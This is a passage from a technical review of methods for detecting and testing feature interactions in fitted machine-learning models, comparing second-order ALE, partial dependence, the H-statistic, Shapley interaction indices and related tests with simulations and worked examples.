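| Overfitted | ALE | 0.60 | 3.14 |

ALE was much noisier, especially for the overfitted model. The validation set had about 2.5 observations per bin, which is still more than the average cell would have in a 100-by-100 grid for the bicycle data. For a feature with no interactions in the true function, the ALE variance in the tuned model was almost as high, at 0.065 on the validation data. Heiß and colleagues suggest that the trees may have learned interactions that the true function lacks.

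Partial dependence has an advantage when features are independent, because it then does not need to extrapolate. In another setting, two interacting features had a correlation of 0.9. For the first feature, the curves estimated from the tuned trees on the training data had a mean squared error of 0.016 for ALE and 0.281 for partial dependence, each measured against its own true curve. Most of the error in partial dependence was bias, which more data would not necessarily remove.

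Heiß and colleagues also applied the estimators directly to the true function, with samples of ten to a million observations. For a feature without interactions, ALE's error fell sharply once there were as many observations as bins, probably because every bin could then contain one. A pair of features needs at least $K^2$ observations for every cell to contain one. In an additive model, however, empty cells cause no error in the pair's surface, because zero is the correct value for them.

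Chang and Chang got similar results with nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average response of nearby training points, fitted to data from six additive functions. With 100 observations per feature and 40 bins, partial dependence was more accurate than ALE for all six functions when the features were independent. When they were strongly dependent, ALE was more accurate for four of the six. Chang and Chang's own method, which evaluates the model at the corners of a small cube around each observation, had a lower error than ALE in every case. But it needs $2^d$ predictions per observation for $d$ features, or 2,048 for the bicycle model, and it estimates only the effects of single features.

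### Checking a surface

The simplest check is to draw the observations on the plot, as Apley and Zhu suggest, or to print the number of observations in each cell. Marking only the empty cells is not enough, because a cell with one observation may be just as unreliable. If empty cells separate two groups of observations, the analyst can also change the fill values and recompute the surface. Any change in the occupied cells shows how much the plot depends on the filling rule.

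A second check is to vary the number of bins, for example from 10 to 20 and 40, and compare second differences across the same rectangle. An interaction that keeps getting stronger as the bins narrow may be noise, or it may be a sharp local pattern that wider bins had blurred. Cell counts help distinguish the two. An interaction that is strong only with very wide bins probably comes from the model's behaviour far from the data.

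Bootstrapping measures the sampling noise more directly. The analyst draws $n$ rows from the data with replacement, recomputes the surface for the same model, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (Okoli, 2025), the manual for the ale package, describes intervals from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. The package can compute these intervals for pairs of features, but it doesn't bootstrap by default. Okoli recommends this data-only bootstrap for models developed with cross-validation, and refitting the model to each sample otherwise. Refitting instead tests whether another training set would have produced the same interaction.

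Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow where data are sparsest. An empty cell stays empty in every resample. A cell with a single observation has the same average in every resample that includes that observation. In the 37% of resamples that omit it, the software fills the cell from its neighbours. The interval therefore reflects little of the variation that new observations would bring. It also doesn't reflect any bias from wide bins, because that bias affects every resample alike.

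Finally, the analyst can compute the surface on both the training data and held-out data, with the same model and bin edges. A difference may mean that the model behaves unusually around its training points, but a held-out set is usually smaller, which also makes its surface noisier. To see how much difference to expect from size alone, the analyst can compute the surface on random subsets of the training data, each as large as the held-out set. For a single published surface, the training data are usually the better choice. In the simulations by Heiß and colleagues, using the training data caused no noticeable bias even for overfitted models, and the larger sample reduced the error. However, they tested only two types of model with few features and did not test pair surfaces.

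## Searching many feature pairs for interactions

A model with $d$ features has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, and an analyst rarely knows in advance which of them interact. Second-order ALE is cheap enough to compute for every pair:

1. Choose the output scale and the number of bins, and use the same ones for all pairs.
2. Compute the pure interaction term of each pair and its variance over the data. Record how many observations each cell holds.
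3. Rank the pairs by this variance, or by its square root to have it in the units of the prediction.
4. Inspect the surfaces of the strongest pairs with the observations drawn on top, and recompute them with other numbers of bins.
5. Compute the second-order $R^2$ to check whether main effects and pair terms are enough. If it is well below 1, no ranking of pairs will describe the model fully.

Each pair takes four predictions per observation, so the 55 pairs of an 11-feature model take $220n$ predictions for $n$ observations. For the roughly 17,400 hours of bicycle rentals, that is 3.8 million predictions, or about 11 seconds at the speed of Apley and Zhu's laptop. Partial dependence surfaces with 100 points per feature would take more than seven hours for the same pairs. With $d$ features, the search takes $2d(d-1)n$ predictions, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the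 number of predictions. The times below assume the same laptop, model speed and number of observations.

| Features | Pairs | Predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | $220n$ | 11 seconds |
| 50 | 1,225 | $4{,}900n$ | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | $19{,}800n$ | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | $1{,}998{,}000n$ | 27 hours |

With many features, it helps to screen them individually first. In the path ALE method of Zhu and Apley, a feature whose total effect equals its main effect has no interactions, so we can drop all its pairs. The screen needs two predictions per observation for each feature. If it leaves 10 of 100 features, the screen and the remaining 45 pairs together take $380n$ predictions, instead of $19{,}800n$ for all pairs without the screen.

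Correlation affects the ranking. Take $f=x_1x_2+0.3x_3x_4$ with standard normal features, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and the other features are independent. The ALE interaction variance is 0.036 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, so the search ranks the second pair higher despite its much smaller coefficient. This ranking suits someone who wants to know where main effects alone describe the model poorly on its own data. Anyone looking for large coefficients in the formula should also check strongly correlated pairs further down the list.

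### Deciding how many pairs to keep

When many pairs are ranked, the top ones tend to look stronger than they are. If the estimates for 55 pairs contain independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, the largest error is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and the pair with that error is likely to rank high. A simple remedy is to rank the pairs on half of the observations and re-estimate the strength of the top pairs on the other half, using the same model.

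If each pair is tested at a p-value threshold of 5%, 55 pairs without any interaction produce 2.75 false findings on average, and 1,225 pairs produce about 61. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the pairs it keeps. For 55 pairs, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/55$, and keeps the first $k$ pairs. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid for any dependence between the tests, but for 55 pairs it divides the thresholds by 4.6.

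*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) introduces LENS, a method for checking whether another training sample would have led to the same interaction. Re-estimating a surface with the same model cannot show this, so LENS trains two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of the data. It computes a centred partial dependence interaction for each feature pair in the first model and measures how much of that pattern the second model reproduces. LENS keeps a pair only if the reproduced amount is at least a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the spread of the predictions. It tests this for each pair on a third part of the data and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

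In French motor insurance data, vehicle age and brand had the strongest interaction in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. Vehicle age and region came fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3%, so LENS rejected the pair. With 179,000 observations for the test, the result for vehicle age and brand was about 370 standard errors above its threshold. No correction for multiple testing could change that decision, and the list of pairs depended almost entirely on where Gao and Sun set the thresholds.

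On ten simulated benchmark functions, LENS found 91% of the interactions that moved predictions by at least 2% of their spread, and it selected no false pairs. DIAMOND, which compares the features with artificial copies, found 45% with the same type of model. But LENS trains each model on only part of the data, which makes weak interactions harder to learn. Like partial dependence, it also relies on extrapolation. An analyst could compare ALE surfaces from two models in the same way, but Gao and Sun's guarantees cover only their own measure.

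### The spread of local effects

Another way to search is to look at the local effects before averaging them. If $x_1$ has no interactions, every observation in a bin has the same local effect, so any spread within the bin comes from interactions. *RHALE* reports the standard deviation of the local effects in each bin alongside the ALE curve. In its opening example, the slope of the response in $x_2$ is 5 if $x_3$ is positive and −5 otherwise. The two groups are equally large, so the ALE curve for $x_2$ is flat, but the standard deviation of 5 shows the strong opposing effects.

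The pair surface for $x_2$ and $x_3$ would also show this interaction. The spread is more useful when pair surfaces miss an interaction. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ of independent standard normal features, every pair term is zero, but the local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, which has a standard deviation of 1. The spread also combines many weak interactions. If $x_1$ interacts with 100 independent features through terms such as $0.1x_1x_2$, each pair has an interaction variance of only 0.01, but the slopes in $x_1$ again have a standard deviation of 1.

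The spread does not identify which features are responsible, and it can be misleading in wide bins. *RHALE* uses derivatives at the observations, which vary within a bin whenever the curve bends. For $f=x_1^2$ and observations spread evenly over a bin from 0 to 1, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.58, although the function has no interaction. The method chooses its bins to limit this error. Ordinary ALE differences avoid this error in an additive model because every observation in the bin moves between the same two edges.

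### Splitting the data into regions

To find out which features cause the spread, we can divide the data into regions where the local effects are more uniform. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, did this for partial dependence and one feature at a time. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, extended the idea to several features at once and to ALE and Shapley values. Their algorithm, GADGET, grows a decision tree:

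1. For each feature of interest, compute the local effects in every bin.
2. For each possible split, such as "temperature below 15°C", add up the squared deviations of the local effects from their bin averages on both sides.
3. Choose the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each side until further splits bring little improvement.

Each final region gets its own ALE curves. In the main test, the slope in $x_1$ was 3 for positive $x_3$ and −3 otherwise, so the first split should be on $x_3$. Over 30 repetitions with a neural network, all three versions of GADGET always split on $x_3$ first when the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ was at most 0.7. At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE version still did so in every repetition, compared with 97% for Shapley values and 70% for partial dependence.

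A harder test included interactions among up to four features, and the correct tree had five regions. The ALE version nearly always found the right features but tended to split too often, with a median of seven regions for boosted trees and nine for a random forest. The partial dependence version had a median of five for both.

The tree can also miss an interaction because each split is chosen only for its immediate effect. For $x_1x_2x_3$, splitting on the sign of $x_3$ does not reduce the spread of the slopes $x_2x_3$, since positive and negative values of $x_2$ remain on both sides. The spread would fall only after a second split, on $x_2$. An analyst who made the first split anyway would find that the pair term of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is zero overall, is about $0.8x_1x_2$ in one half of the data and $-0.8x_1x_2$ in the other.

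On hourly bicycle rentals, one split into working and non-working days removed 88% of the spread for the hour and the working-day indicator. When Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, the algorithm also split the working days by temperature. This reduced the remaining spread in the effect of the hour by 15% but barely changed the spread in the effect of temperature. They take this as a sign that interactions can be asymmetric. However, interactions defined by second differences are symmetric, because the order in which the two features change makes no difference. The asymmetry comes from measuring how much a particular split reduces each feature's spread.

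Screening features by the spread of their effects also shortens the list of pairs. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first dropped the 27 with the most uniform effects. Then, in a step called PINT, they kept the 12 whose spread exceeded what the same algorithm produced on shuffled responses. Together, the two steps reduced the number of pairs from 1,596 to 66.

Regional curves can replace pair surfaces in a report. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that finds regions for ALE, partial dependence and Shapley values, and measures how much of the variance in the predictions the curves reproduce. For a neural network fitted to the bicycle data, one partial dependence curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance. Splitting the curve for the hour, mainly by whether it was a working day, added 18.7 percentage points, and splitting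 the curve for temperature added another 1.1.

Splitting the working-day curve alone would have added 5.5 points, but splitting it after the hour curve reduced the total by 4.5 because both splits describe the same interaction, so Effector rejected it. The same check is useful after an all-pairs search. Adding the pair terms one at a time in ranked order and recording the change in $R^2$ shows how many surfaces are worth presenting.

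Regions work best when the effect of one feature changes abruptly at a threshold in another. If the effect changes gradually, the tree needs many small regions to approximate it, and a pair surface is clearer. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces models that themselves consist of one curve per feature in each region, so they need no separate explanation.

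### SAILS: fitting curves to the local effects

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the local effects to identify the interacting features and describe the form of each interaction. The analyst picks one feature, say $x_1$, and divides the local effects in each of its bins by the bin width to get slopes. For $f=x_1^3+x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $3x_1^2+0.5x_2$. In a narrow bin of $x_1$, the first term is nearly constant, so plotting the slopes against $x_2$ gives a straight line that reflects the interaction alone.

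With more features, SAILS fits an additive model to the slopes in each bin, with one smooth curve for every other feature. If $x_1$ does not interact with $x_3$, the curve for $x_3$ should be flat. An F-test gives a p-value for each curve, and SAILS combines the p-values from all bins by their harmonic mean. Small values dominate this mean, so the harmonic mean of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.003. SAILS then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across features and lists the features whose corrected p-values are below 0.05.

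Computing the local effects of all $d$ features takes $2dn$ predictions. For 11 features this is $22n$, a tenth of what the all-pairs search takes. But the analyst also has to fit an additive model in every bin of every feature, and the results depend on how well these models separate correlated features. Second-order ALE doesn't depend on this separation, because its second differences are exactly zero for any pair that does not interact in $f$.

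The curves also show whether the interaction is a product of single-feature functions. Suppose it is $a(x_1)\,b(x_2)$. Its slope in $x_1$ is $a'(x_1)\,b(x_2)$, so the curves for $x_2$ have the same shape in every bin and differ only in scale. Dividing each curve by its own value at a fixed reference point removes the scale:

$$\frac{a'(x_1)\,b(x_2)}{a'(x_1)\,b(x_2^{\text{ref}})}=\frac{b(x_2)}{b(x_2^{\text{ref}})}$$

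SAILS fits a single curve to these ratios from all bins and classes the interaction as a product if the curve's $R^2$ is at least 0.9. It also checks for the simpler case in which the interaction is linear in $x_1$, where the curves should coincide without rescaling. For other interactions, it accumulates the curves along $x_1$ and double-centres the result, much as second-order ALE does.

A prediction can contain a product-shaped interaction without being a product as a whole. For example, the function $5x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+5)-5$. Taking logarithms would not remove the interaction because of the −5.

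Heiß and colleagues tested the method on nine features, each uniform between −1 and 1, with $x_1$ as the feature of interest. The basic function was

$$3x_1+\sum_{j=2}^{6}x_j+x_1\big(x_2+e^{x_3}\big)+x_1^2\big[x_4+\log(1+|x_5|)\big]+\sin(\pi x_6x_1)$$

so $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$ to $x_6$, and the last three features have no effect. They drew 1,000 observations, repeated each setting 30 times, and applied SAILS directly to the true function, where the correct answers are known.

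| Setting | Detection | Linear in $x_1$ | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Very few false positives | All correct | All correct |
| Correlations up to 0.85 | Still reliable | All correct | Fails for strongly correlated features |
| Independent, with $x_1x_2x_3$ added | Low error rates | Still reliable | No products found |
| Two more complex higher-order terms added | Slightly more false positives | No linear interactions found | No products found |

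Detection worked well even when features were correlated. One of the irrelevant features had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$, and SAILS correctly detected no interaction between them. The product test is much less reliable under correlation. Each fitted curve has a mean of zero within its bin, so if $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, the curves shift up or down from bin to bin and the ratios no longer agree. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a product, but a high score is good evidence of one because the test rarely finds a product where there is none.

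Heiß and colleagues suggest using the fit of the additive models to detect higher-order interactions. In the simulations, this check had little power. With 19 bins, each model fitted eight curves with seven basis functions each to about 53 observations, so it had roughly as many coefficients as observations. The $R^2$ was almost exactly 1 in every setting, including those with higher-order interactions.

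SAILS was also applied to fitted models. In the first setting, an additive model with the correct interactions, two versions of boosted trees and a support vector machine all had a test $R^2$ between 0.80 and 0.82, but SAILS found different interactions in each. For the support vector machine, it often listed every feature. This may well be correct, because the machine's Gaussian kernel is a product over all the features, which makes every pair interact at least slightly. The slopes of a fixed model contain no random noise, so the F-test can give a small p-value even when the interaction is tiny.

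The same thing happened with boosted trees that predicted hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with a test $R^2$ of 0.92. For total solar radiation, SAILS flagged all six other features, with p-values from about $10^{-250}$ to $6\times10^{-10}$ for the weakest, wind speed. None passed the product test, though wind speed came close with 0.889. An analyst would still need a measure of strength, such as the variance of each pair term, to rank the six by importance.

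### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley interaction indices are the main alternative to measures that use partial dependence or ALE. They extend Shapley values, an idea from game theory, so that groups of features also receive a share of each individual prediction. In the most common version, SHAP interaction values, the share of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for one observation is

$$\Phi_{12}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\big[F_{S\cup\{1,2\}}-F_{S\cup\{1\}}-F_{S\cup\{2\}}+F_S\big]$$

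Here $S$ runs over all sets of the other features, and $F_S$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ are fixed at the observation's values. The term in brackets is a second difference, which measures how much the effect of fixing one feature changes when the other is also fixed. With only two features, the formula reduces to half of $f(x_1,x_2)-F_1-F_2+F_\emptyset$, and the other half goes to $\Phi_{21}$. Apart from a constant, this is the centred partial dependence interaction, so it involves the same extrapolation. *REPID* also combines the values for individual observations into a single index for the whole model.

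With more than two features, the Shapley interaction value for a pair includes parts of larger interactions. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features, $\Phi_{12}=x_1x_2x_3/4$, whereas the ALE term for the same pair is zero. A search using Shapley values would therefore flag all three pairs but could not distinguish the three-way interaction from ordinary pair interactions.

For 11 features, the sum for each pair has 512 terms, doubling with each added feature. Tree ensembles allow a fast exact calculation. For other models, analysts use approximations such as random sampling or weighted regression, which *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) compares. *iLOCO* (2025) describes the computation time of both Shapley interactions and the H-statistic as exponential in the number of features. This is true of exact Shapley values for general models,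 but the H-statistic of a pair takes about $n^2$ predictions regardless of the number of features.

Several other versions of the index differ in how they treat larger groups. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that in all of them, a negative value can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. A pair surface often distinguishes these two cases because it covers all the combinations of values.

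### Comparisons between detection methods

The H-statistic has performed poorly in searches for interactions because it divides by the pair's joint effect, which inflates the scores of unimportant pairs. In an early example, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied the statistic to boosted trees on a standard simulated data set where $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. Two pairs of features that had no effect on the response received the highest scores.

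To measure how much this division matters, Gao and Sun ranked feature pairs in the same boosted tree models by different scores and counted how many of the true interactions were in the top 15. The top 15 included 48% of them when ranked by the H-statistic, 88% when ranked by its numerator alone, and 87% when ranked by a Shapley score for tree models. In a smaller comparison, *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) divided each method's score for interacting features by its score for additive ones. The ratio was 41.9 for SHAP interaction values and 13.9 for the H-statistic. It was 1,953 for the paper's own method, mostly because that method's score for additive features was close to zero. Such a ratio is weak evidence of how well a method ranks real interactions of different sizes.

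Herbinger and colleagues made the closest comparison involving ALE, but for single features. The response was $x_1+x_2+x_3-2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$ and a fourth feature had no effect. PINT selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ and rejected the other two features when it used partial dependence or Shapley values, and did the same with ALE apart from a few misses. The H-statistic was above zero even for the irrelevant feature, and there was no obvious cutoff. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because PINT gets its cutoff from models fitted to shuffled responses, and the H-statistic could be given a cutoff in the same way.

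Heiß and colleagues do not compare SAILS with the H-statistic or Shapley indices. There appears to be no published benchmark that ranks pairs by the variance of their second-order ALE terms and compares the ranking with either method's. When features are independent, the ALE and centred partial dependence terms are identical, so ranking pairs by ALE should give the same order as ranking them by the H-statistic's numerator, apart from estimation error. An informative benchmark would therefore need interacting features that are also correlated, because the two rankings can then differ sharply.

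## Testing whether a fitted interaction reflects the data

A search lists the pairs that interact in the fitted model. Those pairs may not interact in the process that generated the data, and even a perfectly estimated ALE surface cannot show whether they do, because the calculation uses only the feature values and the predictions of $f$. Replacing every observed response with a random number after training would not change the surface.

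Even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true function lacks, as Friedman and Popescu warn in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Some spurious interactions are in $f$ but not in the best possible prediction from the available features, $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, so a better model or more data would remove them. Others are also in $f^*$, although the process that generated the data has no such interaction, and even a perfect model would contain them.

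### How models learn spurious interactions

Overfitting and correlated features can both put interactions into $f$ that $f^*$ lacks. An overfitted model fits the random errors in the responses, which do not follow an additive pattern. Zhu and Apley give the example of a model equal to $x_1+x_2$ plus a random error at every point. Its second differences are not zero, so it technically contains an interaction, but that interaction is entirely noise. In their experience, well-tuned neural networks are usually smooth enough to avoid the problem, while boosted trees and random forests are sometimes noisy.

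Correlated features can lead a tree model to fit a spurious interaction. Suppose the response follows a curve in $x_1$, and $x_2$ is almost a copy of $x_1$. A tree that has already split on $x_1$ needs another split in the same branch to follow the curve, and splitting on $x_2$ works nearly as well as splitting on $x_1$ again. A branch that uses both features can create an interaction. To discourage this, Friedman and Popescu multiply the estimated benefit of splitting on a feature by a factor above 1 if the branch already uses that feature. They recommend the largest factor that does not increase the error on held-out data, since too large a factor would also suppress real interactions.

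Omitting a feature can create an interaction in $f^*$ itself, as when month and hour stand in for temperature in a model of bicycle rentals. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) reports another example, from sightings of house finches in the north-eastern United States. The effect of location on the number of birds changed from year to year, which the paper attributes to an eye disease that was slowly spreading through the region. If the data had included how common the disease was in each place and year, a model might have fit the data without the interaction.

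Noisy measurement can have the same result. Suppose the response is $T^2$, where $T$ is a standard normal temperature, and the data contain two thermometer readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each reading is $T$ plus an independent normal error with a variance of 0.5. The best estimate of $T$ is then $0.4(x_1+x_2)$, with a remaining variance of 0.2, so the best prediction of the response is

$$f^*(x_1,x_2)=0.16\,(x_1+x_2)^2+0.2=0.16x_1^2+0.16x_2^2+0.32x_1x_2+0.2$$

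The process involves a single temperature and no interaction, but any good model will learn the product term, however large the sample.

### A square mistaken for a product

The stand-in problem is easiest to see in a small example. The true function is $x_1^2$, but the model has learned $x_1x_2$, and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95. The square has a variance of 2, the product has a variance of $1+0.95^2=1.9025$, and their covariance is $3\times0.95-0.95=1.9$. The variance of the difference is therefore

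$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1^2-X_1X_2)=2+1.9025-2\times1.9=0.1025$$

This is about 5% of the variance of $x_1^2$. If the response contains noise with a variance of 2, the true function has an $R^2$ of 0.50 and the learned product has an $R^2$ of 0.47, once a constant of 0.05 corrects its mean. With about 350 held-out observations, the expected gap between their squared errors would be only two standard errors. An analyst who never fitted the square would have no reason to suspect that the product is wrong.

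| | True function $x_1^2$ | Learned function $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ALE main effect of $x_1$ | $x_1^2-1$ | $0.475(x_1^2-1)$ |
| ALE main effect of $x_2$ | 0 | $0.475(x_2^2-1)$ |
| ALE share of the interaction | 0% | 0.5% |
| $H^2$ | 0 | 1 |

The ALE share (the variance of the pure interaction term divided by that of the predictions) is close to the correct value of zero. The H-statistic, which uses partial dependence, attributes the whole joint effect to the interaction. This favours ALE if the aim is to avoid reporting false interactions and the model will only be used on data like these. But the ALE main effects misrepresent the process because they split the effect of $x_1$ equally between the two features, so most of the spurious interaction becomes a spurious main effect of $x_2$.

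Despite its small ALE share, the learned model would predict poorly if the features later became independent, for example because someone started to control them separately. Its mean squared error relative to $x_1^2$ would rise from 0.10 to 3.90, almost twice the variance of $x_1^2$, so always predicting the mean would be better. Its ALE share on the new data would be 100%. An analyst who expects the correlation to change can recompute the surface on feature values from the new setting, even before any responses are available. The $H^2$ of 1 on the original data would have been a warning, but $H^2$ would also be 1 if the product were the truth.

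### Refitting the model

The simplest test is to train the model again and see whether the interaction comes back:

1. Train on the same data with several random seeds. An interaction that appears with only some seeds depends on chance in the training algorithm.
2. Train on new samples, or on separate parts of the data if there are enough observations. An interaction that disappears was probably a result of sampling noise.
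3. Train other types of model that predict about equally well. An interaction that only one type learns may come from the way that type of model works.

The analyst should compute every surface on the same observations with the same bin edges, so that only $f$ changes. Comparing second differences over the same rectangles is better than comparing interaction strengths, because two models can have equally strong interactions with opposite patterns. Bootstrap samples are convenient for the second step, but they share many observations, so models trained on them may agree more than models trained on separate data would.

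The SAILS experiments showed that models can predict about equally well yet learn different interactions. In the setting with correlated features, Heiß and colleagues found that a support vector machine had learned mostly linear interactions, while boosted trees had learned highly nonlinear ones. An additive model with extra terms for the true interactions learned smooth shapes that were more linear than the true ones. An analyst's conclusions would therefore have depended on which of these models they used.

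Agreement between refits is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models may share the same bias. A regression with a term for $x_1x_2$ but none for $x_1^2$ would learn the product from every sample. Refitting also can't reveal that an interaction comes from an omitted feature or noisy measurement, since every good model should learn it. Refits can also disagree about a real interaction. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nearly identical and $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, some models will use $x_3$ instead.

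### Comparing with a model that cannot use the interaction

A more direct test asks whether the interaction improves predictions. Sorokina and colleagues compare the full model with a restricted one:

1. Train the full model several times with different seeds, or on different parts of the data. Measure its root mean squared error on held-out data and divide it by the standard deviation of the response.
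2. Train a model that may use both features but not their interaction, and measure its error in the same way.
3. Subtract the full model's error from the restricted model's error. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its plots show real interactions as positive.)
4. Accept the interaction if the difference exceeds three standard deviations of the full model's error.

The comparison is fair only if the restriction doesn't increase error when the two features don't interact. A single decision tree fails this requirement because it must not use both features in the same branch. If it always splits on the more important one first, it can never use the other, so its error rises even if the true function is additive. Averaging many such trees does not help. Sorokina and colleagues instead use a sum of trees in which each tree is fitted to what the others leave unexplained. For every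 tree in the restricted model, they grow one candidate without $x_1$ and one without $x_2$ and keep the better one, so both features can contribute to the sum but never within the same tree.

The test case was a known function of ten independent features, with 1,000 training observations and no noise. Removing two unimportant features left 28 pairs, eight of which interacted. The test found six of the eight, missed two weak ones, and gave no false alarms. In the experiments, the threshold came from ten runs with different seeds, so it did not include the uncertainty from a limited test set.

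The test works well when the true function is $x_1^2$ but the fitted model uses $x_1x_2$. A restricted model can learn $x_1^2$, which predicts at least as well as $x_1x_2$, so the analyst would find no support for the interaction. If the true function is the product instead, the best additive model misses only 0.26% of the product's variance at a correlation of 0.95. With a noise variance of 2, it would take about 6,400 held-out observations for the expected gap between the models to reach two standard errors, even if both were as good as possible. The test can therefore show only that an interaction isn't needed to predict data like these, not that it is absent.

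A third feature can hide a real interaction in the same way. If $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$, a model barred from combining $x_1$ with $x_2$ can combine $x_1$ with $x_3$ instead, and its error barely changes. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove every feature whose removal raises the error by no more than three standard deviations. Which of two near-copies remains depends on the order of removal, so a positive result for $x_1$ and $x_2$ may come from an interaction between $x_1$ and the discarded $x_3$.

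Some boosting software lets users specify which features may interact, which makes it easier to compare models with and without an interaction. Heiß and colleagues trained boosted trees with and without a restriction to the true interactions. When features were correlated, the unrestricted model had a higher $R^2$ on the training data (0.913 against 0.878), but the test values were almost equal (0.814 and 0.811), so the additional freedom mostly helped the model fit noise.

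Before testing individual pairs, an analyst can fit an additive model, which excludes all interactions, and compare its accuracy with the full model's. Friedman and Popescu did this on simulated data and on house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, measuring absolute error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the median. Allowing interactions reduced this fraction from 0.61 to 0.49 on the simulated data, but only from 0.37 to 0.33 on the Boston data. If the additive model is just as accurate, there is little reason to interpret any interaction in the full model.

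### Simulating data without interactions

The third test asks how strong an interaction the same procedure would find if there were none. Interaction measures need such a reference. As *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) points out for the H-statistic, its distribution is unknown and there are no critical values to show when it is large enough. Friedman and Popescu generate the reference by simulation:

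1. Fit the full model and compute the interaction strength of each pair.
2. Fit an additive model $f_A$ to the same data, for example by boosting trees with a single split.
3. Shuffle the residuals of the additive model and add them to its predictions. The new response for observation $i$ is

$$\tilde y_i=f_A(x_i)+\big[y_{p(i)}-f_A(x_{p(i)})\big]$$

where $p$ is a random permutation of the observations. For a yes-or-no response, draw new labels from the additive model's probabilities instead.

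4. Train the full model on the new responses with the original settings, and compute the strengths again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Compare each original strength with the simulated values for the same pair.

The simulated data have the original feature values and noise of about the original size, but no interactions. Friedman and Popescu measured interaction strength with the H-statistic, but the variance of the second-order ALE term can be used in the same way. If the bins also stay the same, the interaction strengths computed from the simulated data include the sampling noise of the ALE estimate.

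The number of simulations determines the smallest possible p-value. With ten simulations, it is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is why Friedman and Popescu instead report means and standard deviations from their ten runs. Testing 55 pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction could require p-values below 0.001, and so about 1,100 refits. Another method needs only about 100 refits. It records the strength of the strongest pair in each simulated data set and accepts the original pairs that exceed 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of any false finding when the true function is additive.

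Because the simulated data preserve the correlations, the test can also detect an interaction that was fitted in place of a nonlinear main effect. If the true effect is $x_1^2$ and the learning algorithm tends to replace it with $x_1x_2$, it will do so on the simulated data too, and the original interaction will not look unusual. But if the true effect is $x_1x_2$, the additive model reproduces it almost perfectly at a correlation of 0.95. The simulated responses are then nearly the same as the real ones, so the test has little power, like the comparison with a restricted model. Neither test can reject the interaction between the two thermometers, since that interaction does improve predictions.

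If the additive model is too smooth to follow a curve in the data, the simulated responses are easier to fit than the real ones, and the reference strengths may be too low. Shuffling the residuals assumes that the noise is about equally large everywhere.

Two published trials of the test had different results. Friedman and Popescu simulated 5,000 observations of 100 independent features, eight of which affected the response. The test clearly identified the true interactions among five of them and found no evidence of others among the ten features examined. Sorokina and colleagues tried the test on five data sets generated without noise from the additive function $x_1^2+x_2^2$, with 50 simulations each. In three of the five, the original interaction strength was more than three standard deviations from the simulated mean, even though the function has no interactions. Their own method gave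 no false alarms on the same data. The lack of noise may have contributed, because the residuals then consist entirely of systematic fitting errors, which shuffling turns into random noise. Even so, an analyst should check the test on simulated additive data before relying on it.

Random forests also allow tests that do not require a simulated response. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014) relies on the result that a forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed if each tree uses a suitable subsample, and tests for additivity on a grid of feature values. These tests need many predictions, which makes the variance estimates unstable. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) describes a related permutation test that requires far fewer trees. It swaps trees at random between two forests and measures how the difference in their errors changes. However,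 the test for additivity concerns the average forest over many training samples, so it would still detect a spurious interaction if forests learned that interaction from every sample.

### Simulations with a known truth

Several studies have looked for false interactions in models trained on simulated data. None used second-order ALE surfaces, so they mainly show how readily models learn false interactions.

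In the path ALE simulation by Zhu and Apley, $x_3$ had no interactions but was strongly correlated with $x_2$, which did. With connected paths, the gap between the total and main effect variances of $x_3$ was 0.03 for the boosted trees and 0.05 for the random forest, compared with 0.002 for the neural network. For the irrelevant, uncorrelated feature $x_4$, the gap was below 0.002 in all three models. This is consistent with the trees partly using $x_3$ in place of $x_2$. But $x_3$ also had a strong main effect, which makes trees more likely to split on it.

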